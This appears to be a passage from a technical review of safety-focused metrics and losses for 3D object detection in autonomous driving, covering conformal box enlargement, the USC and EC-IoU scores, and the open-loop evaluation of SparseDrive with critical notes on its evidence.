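Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the confidence threshold first and then the margin. Missed objects count in their calibration because the method matches each one to the nearest remaining box, which must then grow until it covers the object. They measure enlargement as the square root of the growth in area, so it is directly comparable to k. On COCO images, with an allowed error of 5% for box positions, covering whole objects required an average enlargement of 1.58 for the detector DETR.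 The enlargement fell to 1.06 when the boxes only had to cover 95% of the objects' area on average, but they acknowledge that some critical applications need the whole object covered. The enlargement also depends heavily on the detector. At an allowed error of 10%, covering whole objects required an enlargement of 1.32 for DETR and 3.94 for YOLOv8. These figures are for the best settings, and some other settings produced boxes as large as the image.

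Other variants try to add less unnecessary space. In the theorem's worst case, the box grows on all sides to correct an error on one. *TriCCOT* (2026), on detecting objects in space, calibrates each side separately, so a detector that always places boxes too far left gets a correction mainly on the right. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes calibrating each class separately, so that pedestrians need not get the margins of trucks. But on the road, only the predicted class is available, and it may be wrong. In the two-step method of *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), the detector first produces a set of plausible classes, and the box gets the largest margin that any of them requires.

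The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new images, so the detector can fail much more often in fog without violating it. Exchangeability is also hard to ensure on the road, where bad weather lasts for hours. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested this by calibrating the confidence threshold to miss at most 20% of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image.

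## Metrics and training losses that weigh dangerous errors more

Liao's group works on the scores developers use to choose a detector and the losses they use to train it, whereas enlargement leaves the detector unchanged. The group's two measures, USC and EC-IoU, account for the position of the car carrying the detector, which ordinary IoU ignores.

### USC: coverage as seen from the car

Under "uncompromising spatial constraints" (USC), the predicted box must cover the whole object as seen from the car and must not be farther away than the object.

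Liao and colleagues check whether the predicted box covers the object in the image. They project the eight corners of each 3D box onto a plane, as a camera would, and draw the smallest upright rectangle around them. The predicted rectangle must contain the ground-truth one. A predicted box that is too far away can still pass this check if it is also too large, so they check distance in a top-down view. The nearest corner of the predicted box must be no farther from the car than the object's nearest corner, and the box's sides facing the car must not cross the corresponding sides of the object.

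These conditions are looser than full 3D containment because they ignore the far side of the object. A box that covers the back of a truck ahead but ends two metres short of its front can still meet them. Overtaking requires knowing where the truck's front is, but Liao and colleagues consider this a question of efficiency. Once the overtaking car draws alongside, the hidden sides come into view and the conditions apply to them too.

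For boxes that fail, the score shows by how much:

USC = IoGT × ADR

Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) is the share of the object's rectangle in the image that the predicted rectangle covers. The average distance ratio (ADR) compares three points on each box: the nearest corner and the outermost visible corners on the left and right.

ADR = cube root of the product, over the three points, of min(1, true distance / predicted distance)

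A point that is too near counts as 1, so caution costs nothing. (The group's 2026 paper prints "max" instead of "min". This must be a mistake, because every box that is too far away would then get full marks for distance.)

IoGT reverses the ranking of the two boxes described earlier. The 8 by 10 box, which had the higher IoU, has an IoGT of 0.80, and the 15 by 15 box has an IoGT of 1. For distance, suppose a box covers the object in the image but places all three points 2 metres too far away. USC is 20/22, or 0.91, if the points are really 20 metres from the car, and 5/7, or 0.71, if they are really 5 metres away.

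Like containment, USC needs an accuracy score beside it, because boxes placed directly in front of the car would meet both conditions. USC also applies only to boxes that the evaluator has matched to an object, so missed objects and false detections don't affect it. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with NDS, which reflects both:

NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mean USC)

### Comparing the scores with simulated collisions

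Liao and colleagues tested whether detectors with better scores lead to fewer collisions. They used a closed-loop simulation, in which the car follows its own plan and its resulting position affects its next sensor data. They ran 100 parking manoeuvres with each of 12 camera-based detectors and correlated the collision rates with four scores. The table gives the strength of each correlation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

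| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Mean USC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

Mean USC alone is hardly better than NDS. The improvement comes from combining them, which makes sense if mean USC mainly measures how badly boxes are placed and NDS also accounts for missing and false boxes.

The evidence is thin, though. The 12 detectors are FCOS3D, its refinement PGD, and ten variants of PGD. Even if they were independent, the usual 95% intervals would be 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS and 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC, so the ranking of the scores could be partly due to chance. All runs also used a single parking scenario, which has little in common with motorway driving.

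Other researchers have tried to measure safety more directly. Liao and colleagues describe Philion, Kar and Fidler's planner-based metric (2020) as running a planner on both the predicted objects and the ground truth, then comparing the results. This can show that an error doesn't change the car's path, but the result depends on the planner, which a detector's supplier may not have. Deng and colleagues' support distance error (2021) compares the car's distances to the predicted and real objects, both along and across its direction of travel. Liao and colleagues consider it tailored to lidar. USC needs only ordinary 3D boxes and works with any sensor, but it doesn't account for whether the object is near the car's path.

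### Training a detector to cover objects

The group's 2022 preprint turns IoGT into a training loss:

loss = λ × (1 − IoGT) + (1 − λ) × accuracy loss

Here IoGT compares the volumes of the 3D boxes, and λ, which Liao and colleagues set to 0.2, balances safety against accuracy. The accuracy loss is necessary because the first term is zero for any box that contains the object, however large the box. Cheng's 2020 loss, by contrast, penalised oversized boxes too.

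In the 2024 paper, fine-tuning PGD with a combined loss raised its mean USC from 75.35 to 78.54. The same amount of training with the standard loss raised it only to 75.69, so extra training accounts for about a tenth of the gain.

### EC-IoU: counting the near side more

USC gives the same full score to every box that meets its conditions, so it cannot rank those boxes by accuracy. EC-IoU reaches 1 only when the predicted box matches the object exactly. The name is short for ego-centric IoU, and "ego" is the usual term for the car that carries the detector.

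EC-IoU works on the map of the ground and gives each point of the object a weight:

weight = (distance from car to object's centre / distance from car to point)^γ

The centre always has a weight of 1, nearer points have more and farther points less. A larger distance exponent γ increases the contrast, and with γ = 0 the measure becomes ordinary IoU. The full formula is

EC-IoU = weighted shared area / (weighted area of object + area of predicted box outside object)

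The exact weighted area is an integral that is hard to compute for rotated boxes. Liao and colleagues approximate it by multiplying a region's ordinary area by the geometric mean of the weights at its corners. In a test with γ = 8, the approximation stayed close to a numerical integration with 6,000 random points per box. When γ is above 16, the approximation occasionally exceeds 1, so they cap it at 1.

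Suppose γ = 2 and an object 4 metres long and 2 metres wide is centred 10 metres straight ahead. Two predicted boxes are the same size as the object, but one is 1 metre too near and the other is 1 metre too far.

| | 1 m too near | 1 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| Shared area | 6 m² | 6 m² |
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean corner weight of shared area | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Weighted shared area | 6.74 | 5.50 |
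| Weighted object plus area outside it | 8.24 + 2 | 8.24 + 2 |
| EC-IoU | 0.66 | 0.54 |

With γ = 4, the scores move further apart, to 0.72 and 0.48. If the object is 50 metres away and γ is 2, they are nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.59, because all parts of a distant object are at nearly the same distance from the car.

EC-IoU adds a preference between boxes that fit about equally well, but it doesn't measure containment. For a distant object, whose weights are all close to 1, the 8 by 10 box still scores far higher than the 15 by 15 one. The paper also overstates the preference in Lemma 4, which claims that, of two boxes with the same size and IoU, the one with the higher EC-IoU covers points that are nearer on average. This isn't always true, because a few very near points can outweigh many distant ones.

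### Results on nuScenes and KITTI

On nuScenes, EC-IoU revealed a weakness in detecting trucks. For four detectors, EC-IoU on trucks was 0.08 to 0.18 lower than IoU, while for cars the two differed by at most 0.04. Liao and colleagues suggest that a truck's size makes its near side hard for the predicted box to cover, and recommend countermeasures such as enlarging the boxes.

They then fine-tuned PGD on KITTI with a loss of 1 − EC-IoU and, for comparison, with a loss of 1 − IoU. The table gives average precision in percent. All columns but the last use EC-IoU instead of IoU to decide whether a box matches an object. The means also include cyclists.

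| PGD version | Cars | Pedestrians | Mean | Mean with ordinary IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 14.48 | 5.59 | 7.23 | 5.93 |
| IoU loss | 17.95 | 4.45 | 9.36 | 7.21 |
| EC-IoU loss | 18.45 | 5.26 | 10.07 | 7.42 |

The EC-IoU loss gave the best mean scores, even on the ordinary measure. But the plain IoU loss produced three quarters of the same improvement in the EC-IoU mean. The paper reports only the best of ten runs, not their average, so the remaining 0.71-point difference could be due to chance.

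The score for pedestrians, who have the least protection in a collision, fell from 5.59 to 5.26. Liao and colleagues suspect this is because pedestrians are small and the dataset has only 4,487 of them, compared with 28,742 cars. Close pedestrians are also rarer than close cars, and EC-IoU differs little from IoU for distant objects. They suggest giving extra weight to particular classes or distances.

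In the April 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nuScenes and averaged the results over three runs. They fine-tuned PGD and PETR, another camera-based detector, for six epochs (passes through the training data) with either the original loss or EC-IoU. With the original loss, PETR had an NDS of 52.07, more than three points above any version of PGD. On NDS-USC, the two were nearly equal, at 64.10 for PETR and 64.19 for PGD. A developer would clearly prefer PETR when choosing by NDS, but not when choosing by the safety score.

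With EC-IoU and γ = 4, NDS-USC rose to 64.79 for PETR and 65.36 for PGD, and ordinary accuracy also improved slightly. These gains are small, but they appeared in both detectors, and the scores are averages, which are better evidence than a best run.

The same paper compares nine detectors that use cameras, lidar or both. It singles out PGD and BEVFusion, which combines the two sensors, as strong on the usual scores but weaker on mean USC.

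### Help from roadside sensors

A car can also receive data from cameras and lidar at an intersection, which may detect road users hidden from the car. Liao and colleagues evaluated a detector that combines this data with the car's own, from the car's viewpoint. With lidar alone, roadside data raised mAP from 56.98% to 67.49% under ordinary IoU matching, but only from 55.09% to 55.76% under EC-IoU matching. The cooperative detector found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car. With cameras and lidar together, most of the benefit remained under EC-IoU matching, with mAP rising from 60.94% to 68.44%.

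From this last improvement, they estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions at a typical intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies. The estimate assumes that self-driving cars have already halved collisions, and that detection scores and collisions have a correlation of −0.8, a figure guided by the parking simulation. The calculation also treats the random variation in yearly collisions as the variation between detectors, so its result is weak evidence about real intersections.

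### SparseDrive and the limits of replayed drives

In an end-to-end driving model, one network computes the path from camera images, and all its parts train together. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe such a model in *SparseDrive*. The model still detects objects, and it generates several candidate paths. If it predicts that a path would lead to a collision with a detected object, it sets that path's score to zero. The position of an object's bounding box can therefore directly affect which path the model chooses.

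Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to SparseDrive's detection loss and left the other losses and settings unchanged. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| | Standard loss | With EC-IoU, γ = 2 | With EC-IoU, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| NDS | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| EC-IoU of matched boxes | 42.46% | 43.15% | 43.25% |

The collision rate fell by 30% even though NDS also fell slightly. That fits the group's argument that some detection errors matter much more than others, but the test is weak.

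The collision rate is calculated from recorded drives. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) explains that the evaluator places a car-sized box at each point of the planned path, up to three seconds ahead, and checks whether it overlaps with the boxes of recorded vehicles and pedestrians. The car never follows the planned path, and no other road user reacts to it. Sun and colleagues, whose version of the test Liao and colleagues used, acknowledge that such an open-loop evaluation cannot fully represent a model's performance.

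The number of collisions is also tiny. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, count 5,119 valid samples in the nuScenes validation set, so the improvement is from about six collisions per trained model to about four. Sun and colleagues had already reported a collision rate of 0.08% for the small version of SparseDrive without EC-IoU, so Liao and colleagues' retrained baseline was worse than the published model. Liao and colleagues averaged ten runs, which reduces the influence of chance, but they don't report how much the runs differed.

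Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a model can do well on the usual nuScenes planning scores without camera images. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, and a simple network given only the car's motion and a driving command matched leading models. Li and colleagues also fed corrupted images to VAD, another end-to-end model. Simulated rain lowered its detection score (NDS) from 45.5 to 29.1, yet its collision rate fell from 0.33% to 0.29%. A lower collision rate in this test is therefore poor evidence that detection has become safer. The objection applies less strongly to SparseDrive, which estimates the car's speed instead of receiving it from the recording.

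*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as a fast way to develop models and argues that their value depends on the data and metrics used. But a model can do well on nuScenes and still have severe weaknesses. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) tested the original SparseDrive in 2,000 closed-loop runs in which another vehicle was on course to hit the car or blocked its way. It collided in 52.7% of them, while its collision rate on the nuScenes recordings was 0.23% at three seconds. Training on artificial near-collisions lowered the closed-loop rate to 28.2% but raised the rate on the recordings to 0.34%. Liao and colleagues tested the EC-IoU version only on the recordings.
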